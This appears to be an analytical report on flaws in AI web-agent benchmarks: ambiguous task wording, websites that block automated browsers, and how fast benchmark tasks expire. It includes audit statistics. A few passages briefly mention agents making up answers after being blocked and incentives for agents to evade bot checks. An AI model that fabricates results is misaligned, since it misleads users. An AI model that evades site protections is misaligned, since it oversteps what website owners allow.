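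Better preparation may not make annotators agree. In a study by Oliva and colleagues, seven software engineering researchers applied OpenAI's scale to 840 similar problems, with two annotators per problem. They spent a week studying OpenAI's published labels, then met at least weekly to discuss conflicts. Over about 882 hours of work, agreement (alpha) never reached 0.67 in any week, and for tests it once fell slightly below zero. The researchers concluded that whether a description is clear enough is inherently subjective. But the annotators lacked experience with many of the projects, so some of the disagreement may reflect missing knowledge, since a report that puzzles an outsider can be clear to someone who works on the code.

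Disagreement can also come from simple mistakes. *Mind2Web 2* (2025), a benchmark of 130 long web-search tasks, compared a human evaluator's judgements with those of its automated checker on 720 small questions. They differed on 35, and a second person found that the first evaluator had made a mistake in 27 of these. Only one difference came from conflicting evidence, where two websites gave different years. An auditor should check why judgements differ before calling a task ambiguous.

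### Unclear wording in WebVoyager

Web tasks have shorter instructions than software problems, and much of their ambiguity comes from everyday words. Akkil and colleagues found several tasks with unclear wording when they audited WebVoyager, but they don't report how many, so we can't calculate the share of ambiguous tasks from their audit.

The task about a hotel near the Louvre begins "Book a highly-rated hotel" and asks for a swimming pool and free WiFi. Taken literally, the task requires the agent to make a reservation, but according to Akkil and colleagues, the intention is often only to find a suitable hotel. An agent that stops at the hotel's page passes only under the second reading. The literal reading may also make the task impossible to carry out, because a reservation may require an account and a payment card that the agent doesn't have.

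The rewritten task tells the agent to use Booking and to "find" a highly-rated hotel with the same features. This settles whether to reserve, but leaves "highly-rated" undefined. Akkil and colleagues themselves give a "high-rated" recipe as an example of wording that annotators interpret differently. A minimum score, such as 8 out of 10, would remove the ambiguity.

The WebVoyager task about locksmiths that are "open now" is set in Texas City, so "now" could mean the time there or the time where the agent is running. The Agent-E team ran the benchmark from India, and when it is 10 a.m. in India, it is late the previous evening in Texas. An agent that uses its own machine's clock will look for different locksmiths from one that uses Texas time. Anyone grading the attempt the next day also has to know when it took place.

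The rewritten task specifies 10 a.m., so the correct answer no longer depends on the hour of the test. It can still depend on the day, since a shop that opens at 10 on Tuesdays may be closed on Sundays. A complete repair would also name a weekday.

Both rewrites also name the website, as do all the tasks in the revised benchmark. WebVoyager usually implied the website only by starting the agent there, and an agent that got stuck could look for the answer on another site. The revised benchmark counts an answer from another site as a failure, but the agent is at least given the rule.

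Some instructions don't specify what the agent must deliver. If a task is to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing, one annotator might be satisfied once the agent has run the search, while another expects it to name a preprint in its answer. To prevent such differences, Akkil and colleagues wrote guidelines for each task, defining success and failure and including acceptable variations in the answer.

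They report that annotators agreed 95.9% of the time on the revised benchmark, and they take this as a sign of clearer tasks and more reliable evaluation. The figure isn't corrected for chance, and they don't specify exactly what the annotators agreed on. If the annotators judged whether an agent had succeeded, the agreement is strong. OpenAI's Operator, the agent they tested, succeeded on 68.6% of tasks, so chance alone would produce about 57% agreement, and the corrected value would be about 0.90. If the annotators instead judged whether each task was clear, and found 95% of them clear, chance would produce about 90.5% agreement, and the corrected value would be only 0.57.

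*Writing Bug Reports for Software Repair Agents* (Bruno, Giagnorio and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case of this. Two annotators marked which kinds of information the problem reports in SWE-bench Verified contained. They agreed 96.6% of the time on whether a report had a summary, but their agreement corrected for chance was close to zero because nearly every report had one.

High agreement between graders also doesn't show that an instruction has one meaning. The graders had guidelines that told them how to interpret each task, while the agent had only the instruction. Two graders using the same guideline can agree that an agent failed even if it followed a reasonable reading that the guideline excludes. A more direct test would be to show several people the instruction alone, ask each to describe what would count as success, and compare their descriptions with what the checker accepts.

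### Screening tasks as they are written

Benchmark makers can look for ambiguity before release. For Mind2Web 2, one person proposed each task and an expert revised it with them. At least two further people then completed the whole task and looked for ambiguities and overlooked special cases. If they found a problem, the team revised or rejected the task. A language model helped check for ambiguity.

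The team's rules also excluded many unclear tasks from the start. Instructions could not use subjective words such as "good" or "effective", and had to explain any specialist knowledge they relied on. The team allowed requests for the "cheapest" item or for a complete list only if there was a fixed way to check the answer. It left out vague and highly subjective requests, and acknowledges that this limits the kinds of search its benchmark covers.

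Having two people complete each task is a stronger check than having them read it, because many ambiguities appear only when somebody has to choose between two similar buttons or results. But the checkers may share the writers' assumptions, especially since all the annotators were experienced computer science students or professionals. The share of tasks that initially failed the check is also unknown, because tasks were repaired along the way and *Mind2Web 2* doesn't report how many the validators sent back. Screening a task when it is written can't show whether it will stay clear, since "the new model" may refer to one product then and two a year later.

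### Whether agents should have to cope with ambiguity

Removing every unclear task might make a benchmark less realistic. *Asking What Matters* (2026), a study of clarifying questions in software engineering, points out that real requests often leave out important details. A good assistant fills small gaps sensibly and asks about large ones. On this view, an agent that can't deal with "book a hotel" has a real weakness, and rewording the task hides it.

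When an instruction is vague, a fixed checker can't distinguish good judgement from a lucky guess. For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) took 48 tasks and wrote a complete version of each, along with six versions in which the goal, the context or the rules were vague or missing. The checker always scored agents against the complete version. Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs with complete instructions, but in only 25.0% with vague goals. In one task, a request to count the lines in a file became a request for a suitable summary. An agent that wrote a sensible summary other than a line count would fail.

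When the instructions left out the rules, agents finished the work in 77.5% of runs, slightly more often than with complete instructions. None of these runs counted as a success, because every agent that finished had broken a rule that had been left out.

Asking questions didn't help the agents either. Nobody answered, and a task waiting for an answer counted as incomplete, although Huang and colleagues accept that waiting can be the right thing to do. To estimate how much answers would have helped, which an ordinary score leaves out, they replaced each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's results on the complete version of the task. Success rose from 12.5% to 36.6% on tasks with missing goals and from 25.0% to 31.6% on tasks with vague goals.

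These failures are still informative in *AM-Bench* because it has a complete version of every task for comparison. An old benchmark that is ambiguous by accident has no such version, so its users can't tell how many failures come from the wording.

Other benchmarks let agents ask a simulated user for clarification. *Ambig-SWE* (2025) runs the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified in three ways: with the full description, with a summary that hides details, and with the same summary plus a simulated user who knows the full description. The difference between the last two shows how much an agent gains by asking. In *LHAW* (2026), the simulated user answers only questions about the information that was removed. The paper found that vague phrases such as "the file" can be harder for agents than missing information, because agents often guess confidently instead of noticing that they need to ask.

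An agent should also recognise when it doesn't need to ask. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate mobile phones, distinguishes between details the agent can infer from the user's history and details only the user can supply. The best agent obtained only 44.3% of the details it had to ask for.

The case for realism therefore supports building tests with deliberate gaps and a way to ask about them, but it gives little reason to keep accidental ambiguity in a benchmark with a fixed checker. Removing that ambiguity doesn't require spelling out everything. Using its scale, OpenAI kept descriptions with gaps that an engineer could sensibly fill, so agents on SWE-bench Verified still have to use some judgement about what the user wants.

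## Excluding websites that block automated browsers

WebVoyager has 43 tasks on the Cambridge Dictionary website. *Back to Basics* ran two versions of a web agent on them, and 93% of the 86 attempts ended with the agent reporting a Cloudflare bot check. On each of the other 14 WebVoyager sites, at most 2.4% of attempts ended this way. The dictionary tasks may be clear and easy for a person to carry out, but the blocked attempts don't show whether the agent can look up a word.

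Bot protection can stop an attempt by interrupting the visit with a CAPTCHA, replacing the page with an error message (a refusal), or cutting off visitors who send too many requests (a rate limit). *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (Chen, Chen and Karray, 2026) measured how popular sites treat AI agents and found that 82% of denials were plain refusals, 7% were requests that the site never answered, and 3.9% were demands for payment. In all these cases the attempt ends before the agent's planning, reading or clicking can affect the result. A checker that finds no correct answer then records an ordinary failure.

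### Why two honest audits can disagree

Whether a task is blocked depends on the site, the browser, the network address, the request rate and the day.

The choice of browser can double the number of blocked sites. In *Detecting Bot Detection*, Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) visited the homepages of 10,000 popular sites from a German data centre, using four browser set-ups over a few days. Chromium got an error typical of blocking on 15.2% of sites when it ran headless (without a visible window), but on only 7.2% with a window. Firefox got one on 6.8% either way.

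The network has a smaller effect. The sites that Chen and colleagues could compare refused AI agents three to four percentage points less often on a home connection than on a campus network.

Whether a site blocks an agent can also depend on whether the site can verify who is visiting. Chen and colleagues collected 180 pages from sites that had blocked a program identifying itself as Claude-User, the name of Anthropic's tool for fetching pages on a user's behalf. When they requested the same pages through Anthropic's real tool, which connects from addresses the company publishes, they received 77% of them. An academic group and a large AI company could therefore run the same model on the same tasks and find different tasks blocked.

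Evaluators can also cause blocks by sending requests too quickly. *Back to Basics* reports that bot checks became more frequent as more requests came from one address. Its Online-Mind2Web evaluation therefore ran at most one attempt per site at a time, with a two-minute wait before the next.

Websites that block AI agents usually still block them a few days later, but this can change over months. When Chen and colleagues repeated their requests after four to five days, 98.6% of the refusals of AI agents recurred. But XLANG Lab found that the car-rental site Budget, which OSWorld uses, had started showing CAPTCHAs. WebVoyager was meant to avoid sites with CAPTCHAs, yet by March 2026 Akkil and colleagues reported that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary sometimes showed them or denied access. In October, *Back to Basics* encountered a check on nearly every visit to Cambridge Dictionary but hardly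 ever on Amazon. The difference could be due to the date or the network.

The audits of Online-Mind2Web disagree even more. Xue and colleagues left out strongly protected sites when they built the benchmark in 2025. *WebHarbor* later counted 38% of its tasks as blocked, while *Back to Basics* removed 20 of 300, or 6.7%. The task lists may have differed slightly, since the maintainers replaced 36 tasks in November 2025, but this can't account for a gap of more than 30 percentage points. Both counts may be correct, but each reflects the conditions of the audit as well as the benchmark.

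### The nine sites removed from Online-Mind2Web

Nobody had published a list of impossible tasks for Online-Mind2Web, so *Back to Basics* looked only for sites that blocked its agent's network. It ran two versions of the agent on all 300 tasks. It removed a site and all its tasks if at least half of the attempts on that site ended with the agent reporting a CAPTCHA, denied access or a similar block.

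| Website | Tasks removed | Attempts that ended at a block |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs.com | 8 | 9 of 16 |
| Google Shopping | 4 | 8 of 8 |
| Target | 2 | 3 of 4 |
| BoardGameGeek, CVS, Kaggle, SourceForge, Uniqlo | 1 each | 2 of 2 each |
| Phys.org | 1 | 1 of 2 |

A CAPTCHA at a login or sign-up step did not count as a block, because a task may not need an account. An agent that tries to sign up when it only has to read a page has made a mistake, and removing the task would hide it. However, the rule misses real blocks on tasks that do need an account.

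The team tested every agent on the same 280 tasks and never removed individual attempts. If it had dropped each blocked attempt, an agent that triggered more checks would have been tested on fewer tasks.

The rule is less reliable for sites with few tasks. Suppose a site blocks 30% of visits at random. With one task and two attempts, it has a 51% chance (1 − 0.7²) of blocking at least one attempt, which is enough to remove it. With eight tasks and 16 attempts, it has only about a 7% chance of blocking the eight or more needed for removal. Six of the nine removed sites had a single task. Five of them blocked both attempts, and the sixth, Phys.org, blocked one.

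The rule also depends on the agent's final answer, so it misses attempts in which the agent was blocked and made up a result. A reviewer could find these attempts by checking the screenshots.

Some of the removed tasks were at least sometimes possible. In nine of the 40 attempts on the removed sites, the agent reported no block. The agent's scores before and after the removal, 25.7% and 26.1%, imply that it had passed about four of the 20 removed tasks. Only five of the 560 attempts on the remaining tasks ended at a block. All five were on Apartments.com, which stayed in the benchmark because it had blocked fewer than half of the 16 attempts on it.

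### Four policies and their effect on scores

An agent's benchmark score depends on how the evaluator handles tasks on websites that block the agent.

Xue and colleagues excluded sites that block automated browsers beforehand. The agent then scores 50% regardless of how many sites are blocked, so the result is easy to interpret. But it covers only the sites the auditors could access, and it stays accurate only while agents can still access them.

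Other evaluators count a block as a failure. The score is then:

score = share of tasks reached × success rate on those tasks

If 20 tasks are blocked, the agent scores 46.7%. If 38% are blocked, it scores 31%. This policy can also reverse a ranking. An agent that solves 55% of the tasks it reaches but is blocked from 20% of all tasks scores 44%, below the 46.5% scored by an agent that solves 50% and is blocked from 7%.

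Akkil and colleagues compared 11 published evaluations on WebVoyager. Three of them, one of the agent Wilbur and two of Agent-E, counted CAPTCHAs as failures. Akkil and colleagues could not determine how the other eight treated CAPTCHAs, and they could identify the country the agent ran from in only three of the 11. Readers therefore can't tell how much of the difference between two published scores comes from websites blocking the agents.

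In their own version of WebVoyager, Akkil and colleagues let a person step in only when a CAPTCHA appears on a website that the task requires. They allow retries after outages, CAPTCHAs and rate limits, but not after the agent's own errors. Retries after those errors would inflate scores, because an agent that succeeds half the time would reach 75% if it could retry every failure once.

If the help always works, the score estimates how the agent would do if every site admitted it. In the example, the score stays at 50% if the protected tasks are as hard as the rest. But somebody has to watch the attempts, and the result no longer describes an agent working alone. A person also can't do much about a plain refusal, the most common kind of denial Chen and colleagues found. The rules don't specify how to score a task when the site refuses every retry.

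XLANG Lab moved some OSWorld tasks to equivalent sites, for example from SeatGeek to Ticketek, a competing ticket seller. This keeps the number of tasks and, roughly, their goals, but the new site may be easier or harder to use. Xue and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the same goal can vary greatly with the website's design. If the agent in the example solves 14 of 20 tasks on the new sites when it would have solved ten on the old ones, its score rises from 50% to 51.3% without any change in ability. The new site may also start blocking agents later.

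### How many popular sites refuse agents

The most detailed figures come from Chen and colleagues, who requested pages from the 10,000 most popular web domains in October 2026 and could compare 4,705 distinct sites. They checked whether each site served pages to an ordinary browser but refused the same browser when it gave the name of an AI agent.

When requests came from the campus network, 17.7% to 21.2% of sites refused the tools that fetch pages for users of ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity. Crawlers that collect pages in bulk to train AI were refused by 25.3% to 27.8% of sites, Firefox by 0.5%, and an unknown research bot by 5.7%.

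These figures don't directly predict how many benchmark tasks will be blocked. They could be too high, because many browsing agents run in a Chromium-based browser that identifies itself only in generic terms, as *FP-Agent* (2026) notes. Sites can't refuse such agents by name. The figures could also be too low, because Chen and colleagues counted only sites that had let in their ordinary browser, and they requested pages without doing searches or filling in forms, actions that might set off further checks.

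The 7% to 15% that Gundelach and colleagues found is closer to what a benchmark would encounter, because their automated browsers did not identify themselves as AI agents. However, they visited only homepages, and they say about 18% of the blocked sites may have had other causes, such as geographic restrictions or faulty servers.

Some of the blocking is recent. According to *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026), Cloudflare began to block AI crawlers by default in July 2025. Cloudflare's protection also affects tools that act for a user. Chen and colleagues found that 27% of sites behind Cloudflare refused ChatGPT's page-fetching tool, while only 0.9% refused the unknown bot.

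Auditors can't use robots.txt, the file in which many sites list what automated visitors may access, to find the sites that block automated browsers. In the study by Chen and colleagues, 88% of the refusals that page-fetching tools received came from sites whose robots.txt did not forbid them, and 62% of the sites that forbade such a tool served it anyway. An audit based only on test visits will therefore keep some sites whose owners have asked agents to stay away. Benchmark makers who want to respect those wishes also have to check robots.txt.

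### Which sites drop out

Excluding blocked sites can distort a benchmark because they aren't a random selection. Chen and colleagues sorted the popular sites by category and found that travel sites refused page-fetching tools most often (36.9%), followed by shopping and health sites (29.3% each). Software sites refused them least often (11.5%). The travel and health figures are less certain because they come from only 83 and 66 sites.

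The removals from Online-Mind2Web fit this pattern. Sixteen of the 20 tasks were on shopping or health sites, counting Google Shopping and the pharmacy chain CVS. Xue and colleagues wanted the benchmark to approximate how people use web agents. If people often want agents to compare products or book trips, excluding sites that block automated browsers removes a disproportionate share of these tasks.

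Excluding blocked sites doesn't remove travel and shopping from a benchmark entirely, since most sites in both categories still allow agents. Evaluators could also replace a blocked shop with a less popular one. Among sites ranked between 10,000 and one million, only 13.2% of shopping sites and 11.6% of travel sites blocked the page-fetching tools. But a benchmark of obscure shops would be less representative of the sites people use most.

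A site's hosting company also affects whether it is excluded. Gundelach and colleagues found that 37% of sites hosted by Cloudflare blocked at least one of their four browser set-ups, compared with 26.4% at its competitor Akamai and 5.1% at Google. Within the top 10,000 sites, popularity made almost no difference. They argue that sampling sites evenly across popularity ranks can't correct for this, because researchers don't know a site's host before visiting it. This seems too pessimistic, since Gundelach and colleagues looked up the hosts of nearly 900,000 sites from public address records. Evaluators could do the same and report the hosts of the sites they exclude, although this wouldn't restore the missing tasks.

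Excluding sites that block automated browsers might also change the quality of the remaining news sources. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) found that 16.9% of reputable news sites actively blocked two of Anthropic's agents, compared with 9.8% of misinformation sites. The effect is small, however, as the study's counts imply that exclusion would raise the share of misinformation sites in the sample from about 16.6% to 17.7%.

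The effect of exclusion on the average difficulty of the tasks is harder to predict. When Akkil and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator, it succeeded on every Apple task but only 35% of those on Booking. Excluding a site like Booking would therefore raise the agent's score, while excluding one like Apple would lower it. Evaluators can't be sure which way their own exclusions change the score, because nobody can test the agent properly on the blocked sites.

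Few researchers report such losses. Gundelach and colleagues examined 81 studies that used automated browsers to measure the web and found that 83% did not discuss blocking. Those studies concern security and privacy rather than AI agents, but the gaps that Akkil and colleagues found in WebVoyager evaluations suggest that agent researchers also tend to underreport blocking.

### Disputes and standards on access

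The law on agents' access to websites is still unsettled. In March 2026 a US court temporarily barred the AI company Perplexity from using its shopping agent on Amazon, according to PYMNTS's *Appeals Court Overturns Ban on Perplexity AI Shopping Agents on Amazon* (2026). An appeals court lifted the ban in August. The judges thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that the agent had "accessed" its servers in violation of computer hacking laws, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the court regarded the user as the one accessing the site. In September the appeals court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

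The ruling concerned a temporary ban, so it doesn't settle the whole dispute. It also doesn't require Amazon to switch off its bot checks. An agent may therefore be legally allowed to attempt a benchmark task on Amazon and still be blocked.

A technical standard called Web Bot Auth could make access more predictable. An agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets the site verify who runs it. The Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, has a working group on this and published a draft in September 2026. Chen and colleagues favour signatures because even a small developer could prove its identity without owning a published range of IP addresses. But the system is voluntary, and *FP-Agent* points out that some browsing agents don't identify themselves.

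Signatures would probably reduce blocks caused by mistaken identity. They would also make it easier for a site to admit one company's agent and refuse another's. An evaluator would then have to report whose signature the agent used, because the same model could reach different tasks under a different signature.

### Whether blocks should count against an agent

One reason to count blocks is that they are part of the real web. If a bot check stops an agent from ordering something from Target, the user still doesn't get the order. Chen and colleagues had six language models answer questions about web pages. When the models received a block page instead of the real one, their answers were almost always materially different. Developers also have some influence over whether their agents are blocked, for example by making them send requests more slowly.

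A block often reflects the relationship between a site and a company, which is a reason not to count it as a failure by the agent. Anthropic's tool got most of the pages that had refused an unverified program with the same name, for reasons unrelated to its skill at using websites. Counting blocks as failures also gives developers a reason to make their agents evade bot checks. Akkil and colleagues consider it unrealistic and ethically problematic to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own.

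Whether to exclude websites that block automated browsers depends on the purpose of the test. Someone choosing an agent for everyday use needs to know how often websites will block it, while a researcher comparing two models needs to keep differences in access from distorting the result. Evaluators can serve both by reporting the share of tasks the agent reached separately from its success rate on those tasks, along with the network, browser, request rate and dates. For example, a score of 46.5% could be reported as 93% of tasks reached and 50% of those solved.

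It is still fair to test how an agent behaves after a website blocks it. The agent can tell the user that the site refused access, or it can invent an answer. A checker that records only success or failure gives both responses the same score, although the honest report is far more useful.

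## What the audits of Mind2Web counted

Two teams have checked Mind2Web's tasks against the live web. In 2024, Pan and colleagues found that 12% of the tasks they examined had expired. In 2025, Xue and colleagues found that 47% of theirs "are either invalid or have outdated ground-truth trajectories". The teams examined different tasks and counted different things as defects, which could account for most of the gap, so the figures don't establish that the share of broken tasks almost quadrupled in about a year.

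### The Mind2Web-Live audit

Pan and colleagues first excluded every task with a time-sensitive description, such as one that mentions a specific date. Of the remaining tasks, they took 601 at random from Mind2Web's training set and all 179 from one of its three test sets. Annotators then tried to carry out these 780 tasks on the live websites and record them again.

| Outcome | Tasks | Share of the 780 |
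|---|---|---|
| Expired | 96 | 12.3% |
| Dropped as ambiguous or hard to score | 142 | 18.2% |
| Kept | 542 | 69.5% |

The 96 expired tasks no longer applied because the website had changed its content or the way it worked. The other 142 are harder to interpret because they were dropped for either of two reasons. Some had ambiguous instructions, which is a defect in the task. For others, the annotators could not clearly define key nodes, the states that the checker uses to measure progress. This is a limitation of the checker, since an instruction can be clear even if the routes to its goal share no state that a program can recognise. Ambiguous instructions therefore account for at most 18.2% of the tasks, and possibly much less.

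The team also reworded 51 instructions for clarity. If it kept all 51 of those tasks, it dropped or changed 289 tasks in total, or 37.1%. The audit's defect rate can therefore be 12.3%, 30.5% or 37.1%, depending on whether "defective" means expired, unusable for the new benchmark, or in need of any change.

The standard for dropping a task also seems to have varied. The annotators dropped 163 of the 601 training tasks (27.1%) but 75 of the 179 test tasks (41.9%). Deng and colleagues had split the tasks between these sets at random, so about the same share of each should have been defective. If so, chance alone would produce a difference this large less than once in a thousand audits. Perhaps the annotators were stricter with the test tasks because agents' published scores depend on them. Pan and colleagues don't report how many of the dropped tasks in each set had expired, so it is unclear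 whether the 12.3% would also change under a stricter standard.

One annotator recorded each task, and two others reviewed the key nodes. The annotators were some of the paper's authors and five computer science undergraduates, who trained together and met regularly to discuss difficult cases. This probably made their decisions more consistent, but the paper doesn't report how often they agreed that a task had expired. The team paid annotators per completed task, with bonuses for quality. If dropped tasks earned nothing, annotators had a reason to keep doubtful tasks, but also to give up quickly on difficult ones.

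The team drew tasks from two of Mind2Web's sets, which contain 1,261 of its 2,350 tasks and cover only travel, shopping and entertainment websites. Deng and colleagues put every task on information and service websites into a different test set, which the audit left out. The 12.3% therefore applies only to tasks without dates in three of Mind2Web's five broad domains.

### The Online-Mind2Web audit

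Xue and colleagues drew 650 tasks at random from the original dataset and don't mention removing dated tasks first. They looked for ambiguous tasks, tasks on websites with strong bot protection, and "invalid" tasks, which no longer work because the website's structure has changed, a necessary feature has disappeared, or the task is outdated.

The reported 47% corresponds to about 306 of the 650 tasks, which leaves about 344. The team kept 167 of these Mind2Web tasks, chosen to be as different from each other as possible, so 167 out of 650, or 26%, understates the share of tasks that were still usable.

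It also rewrote 24 tasks, mostly by changing a requirement to make the task solvable or by clarifying the wording. The other 109 of the 300 tasks were new or came from Mind2Web-Live. The 24 rewrites don't show how many defective tasks could be repaired, because the team needed only enough tasks to fill the benchmark.

### Why 47% of the tasks are not impossible

The 47% figure for Mind2Web combines invalid tasks with tasks whose reference path is outdated, and Xue and colleagues don't report how many belong to each group. Agents may still be able to complete a task by another route when its recorded path no longer works, so it would be wrong to report that 47% of the tasks are impossible.

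An outdated path causes little trouble in Online-Mind2Web. A language model judges each attempt from the instruction, the agent's actions and selected screenshots, without comparing it with a recording. The benchmark uses only the number of steps a human annotator needed, to rate tasks as easy, medium or hard. If a task's path has changed but its goal can still be reached, the maintainers only have to count the steps again. In a benchmark that scores each click against a recording, the same task would be useless on the live site.

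Some of the tasks labelled "invalid" may still be possible to pass. One reason a task could be labelled invalid was that it no longer produced valid results. But the Online-Mind2Web checker is instructed to accept an attempt that finds no matches if the agent performed the required actions correctly. For example, if a task is to search for a television that the shop has stopped selling, an auditor could reasonably reject the task as outdated, while the checker could pass an agent that applied the right filters and got an empty page.

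It is also unclear whether the 47% includes ambiguous and blocked tasks. Xue and colleagues list these separately from invalid tasks, which, read literally, means the 47% excludes them. But the figure appears in a general description of whether the sampled tasks were still viable, where "invalid" could cover all three problems. If the 47% excludes them, more than 47% of the tasks are defective, although the share that nobody could carry out may still be much lower.

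None of this affects the original Mind2Web, because its saved pages don't change. The 47% estimate applies to tasks moved to the live web.

### Sampling error

Because Xue and colleagues examined a random sample, the rate in the full dataset could be slightly higher or lower than 47%. The standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between random samples of this size, is:

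√(0.47 × 0.53 / 650) ≈ 0.0196, or about 2 percentage points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which gives 43.2% to 50.8%.

This formula assumes an unlimited supply of tasks, but Mind2Web has only 2,350, and the sample contains more than a quarter of them. Multiplying the margin by a correction accounts for this:

√((2,350 − 650) / (2,350 − 1)) ≈ 0.85

The corrected interval is 43.7% to 50.3%. A margin of five percentage points either way would have required checking only about 330 tasks.

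The corrected interval applies only to Mind2Web. An estimate of the rate for similar tasks on other websites is more uncertain, because tasks on the same website tend to break together. If an airline rebuilds its booking page, all its booking tasks may fail at once. The 650 tasks come from at most 137 websites, or about 4.7 tasks per site. If the correlation between defects on the same site were 0.2, where 0 means that tasks break independently and 1 that they always break together, the uncorrected margin would grow from 3.8 to about 5.1 points.

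Mistakes by the reviewers could matter more than any of this. If they wrongly rejected 15% of the sound tasks but caught every defective one, the true share of defective tasks would be about 38%. If they missed 15% of the defective tasks but rejected no sound ones, it would be about 55%. These error rates are hypothetical, but reviewers do reject sound tasks. Browser Use removed 55 WebVoyager tasks as impossible, and Akkil and colleagues considered many of them merely difficult.

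A larger sample wouldn't correct such mistakes, but a second reviewer for each task would at least reveal how common they are. Xue and colleagues used at least two annotators, and a third to settle conflicts, when they judged whether agents had succeeded. For the audit of the tasks, the paper and its appendices report no similar procedure and no measure of agreement.

### Whether age explains the gap

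The second audit came later, so some increase is to be expected. Deng and colleagues published Mind2Web in June 2023. Pan and colleagues describe it as one year old at the time of their audit, and the data files on the *Mind2Web-Live* page, where iMeanAI, the company behind that benchmark, distributes it, are dated 28 May 2024. Xue and colleagues published their paper in April 2025, about 1.8 years after Mind2Web's release.

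Suppose that 12.3% of the tasks that still work expire each year. The share that has expired after t years is then:

1 − (1 − 0.123)^t

After 1.8 years this comes to 21%, less than half of the 47% that the second audit found. Sampling error barely changes the result, since the first audit's 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 14.6% would give between 17% and 25% over the same period.

The exact dates make little difference to the projection either. Workers recorded at least some of the tasks around March 2023, a few months before the release. Counting from then puts the first audit at about 14 months and the second at about 24, and lowers the projection slightly, to 20%.

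Age alone could explain the gap only if tasks had started expiring much faster. Of every 100 tasks, about 88 still worked after a year, and only 53 would have worked ten months later. That is a loss of about 47% of the remaining tasks per year, compared with 12.3% in the first year. Redesigns could cause such a jump on a single website, but a jump this large is unlikely across more than a hundred.

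When Pan and colleagues rechecked their 542 tasks over three months, only seven had expired, a rate of about 5% per year. The rate may be lower because the first audit had already removed the tasks that broke fastest. If so, a benchmark would lose the most tasks in its first year, and the projection of 21% would be too high.

### Dates and changed paths

Two differences between the audits could raise the second figure. First, Xue and colleagues apparently included tasks with dates, which Pan and colleagues left out. Second, only Xue and colleagues counted outdated reference paths. In the first audit, annotators re-recorded every surviving task, so a task whose old path had stopped working got a new one and counted as kept.

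A rough calculation shows how much the dated tasks could matter. The test set that supplied 179 tasks to the first audit originally had 252. If the team left out the other 73 because they were time-sensitive, such tasks make up about 29% of the set. Suppose that the same share applies to all of Mind2Web, that every one of these tasks had become invalid by 2025, and that the others expired at the constant rate above. The total would be:

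29% + (71% × 21%) ≈ 44%

This is close to the 47%, even though it doesn't count any changed paths. But it treats every task with a date as one that expires, and some don't, because a date without a year recurs and some tasks are about the past. One of the new tasks in Online-Mind2Web, written in 2025 or shortly before, is to find graduate computer science courses at Berkeley in the autumn semester of 2023. Whoever wrote it evidently thought an agent could still do it.

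Changed paths could have a similar effect. During the three-month recheck, Pan and colleagues found 11 tasks with a changed path for every seven that had expired. If the same ratio held from the beginning, the combined rate of both problems would be 18/7 times the rate of expiry alone. After 1.8 years, the share of tasks with either problem would be:

1 − (1 − 0.123)^(1.8 × 18/7) ≈ 46%

The close match with 47% is partly luck. The ratio comes from only 18 tasks, so sampling error could put the estimate anywhere from about 32% to 69%. A more cautious estimate from the same data assumes that tasks developed problems only as fast as they did during those three months, when 18 of 542 did. At that rate, about 22% would have had one after 1.8 years.

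Either difference alone could therefore explain most of the gap. Under the more pessimistic assumptions, the two together would more than explain it, since the total would reach 61%. So either some of these assumptions are wrong or Xue and colleagues were lenient about some of the defects. For example, they may have accepted a dated task if changing the year repaired it, or counted a path as outdated only if it had changed substantially. A path recorded as clicks on particular page elements can fail after a very small redesign, so the rate depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers compared the old recording with the new page.

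A list of the 650 tasks with a reason for each rejection would settle most of these questions. Readers could then remove the dated tasks and the changed paths and compare the remaining share with the 12.3% from the first audit. Without such a list, the two audits are compatible with anything from a steady rate of decay to a moderate acceleration.

### The update log of Online-Mind2Web

The second audit produced a benchmark, *Online-Mind2Web*, which is a third source of evidence. Xue and colleagues promised to replace tasks that became outdated or infeasible, and they record each replacement on the benchmark's dataset page.

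| Date | Tasks replaced |
|---|---|
| 5 April 2025 | 6 |
| 3 November 2025 | 36 |
| 23 November 2025 | 2 |
| 11 December 2025 | 5 |
| 14 December 2025 | 2 |
| 2 January 2026 | 1 |

As of mid-March 2026, the log had no later entries. It lists 52 replacements, which affect 49 of the 300 tasks (16.3%) because three tasks were replaced in April and again in November.

The maintainers made the first six replacements in the month the paper appeared, so these probably corrected mistakes in the original selection. They replaced another 46 tasks, 15.3% of the benchmark, over the following nine months. That is about 20% per year, which is faster than the 12.3% in the first audit even though reviewers had recently checked these tasks. However, the 20% includes tasks on websites that had started to show CAPTCHAs, while the 12.3% covers only expired tasks. Even at 20% per year, only about 33% of tasks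 would have failed after 1.8 years, so this rate doesn't explain the 47% either.

Three of the six tasks replaced in April had to be replaced again within seven months, while 11% of the other tasks needed replacing in that time. This suggests that some parts of the benchmark are less stable than others. If every task had been equally likely to fail, the chance of so many repeats would have been about one in 40. The maintainers try to keep each replacement on the same website, so a site that changes often or has begun to block agents can make the new task unusable too.

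The dates in the log show when the maintainers acted, which may be long after a task broke. The log has no entries between early April and early November 2025, followed by 36 replacements on a single day. Those 36 tasks are unlikely to have all failed that autumn. Agents tested in the summer of 2025 probably faced some tasks that no longer worked, but the log doesn't show which.

### Why user reports miss broken tasks

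The maintainers replaced the 36 tasks in November in response to user feedback, and on the dataset page they ask anyone who finds an outdated task to contact them. A broken task therefore stays in the benchmark until somebody notices it, realises the agent was not at fault, and reports it.

The first two steps are difficult when agents fail often. In *Back to Basics*, the best of six versions of a web agent completed 33.9% of 280 Online-Mind2Web tasks, leaving about 185 failures. If ten of those tasks were broken, someone would have to find them among 175 ordinary failures, and nobody could tell from the score that they were there.

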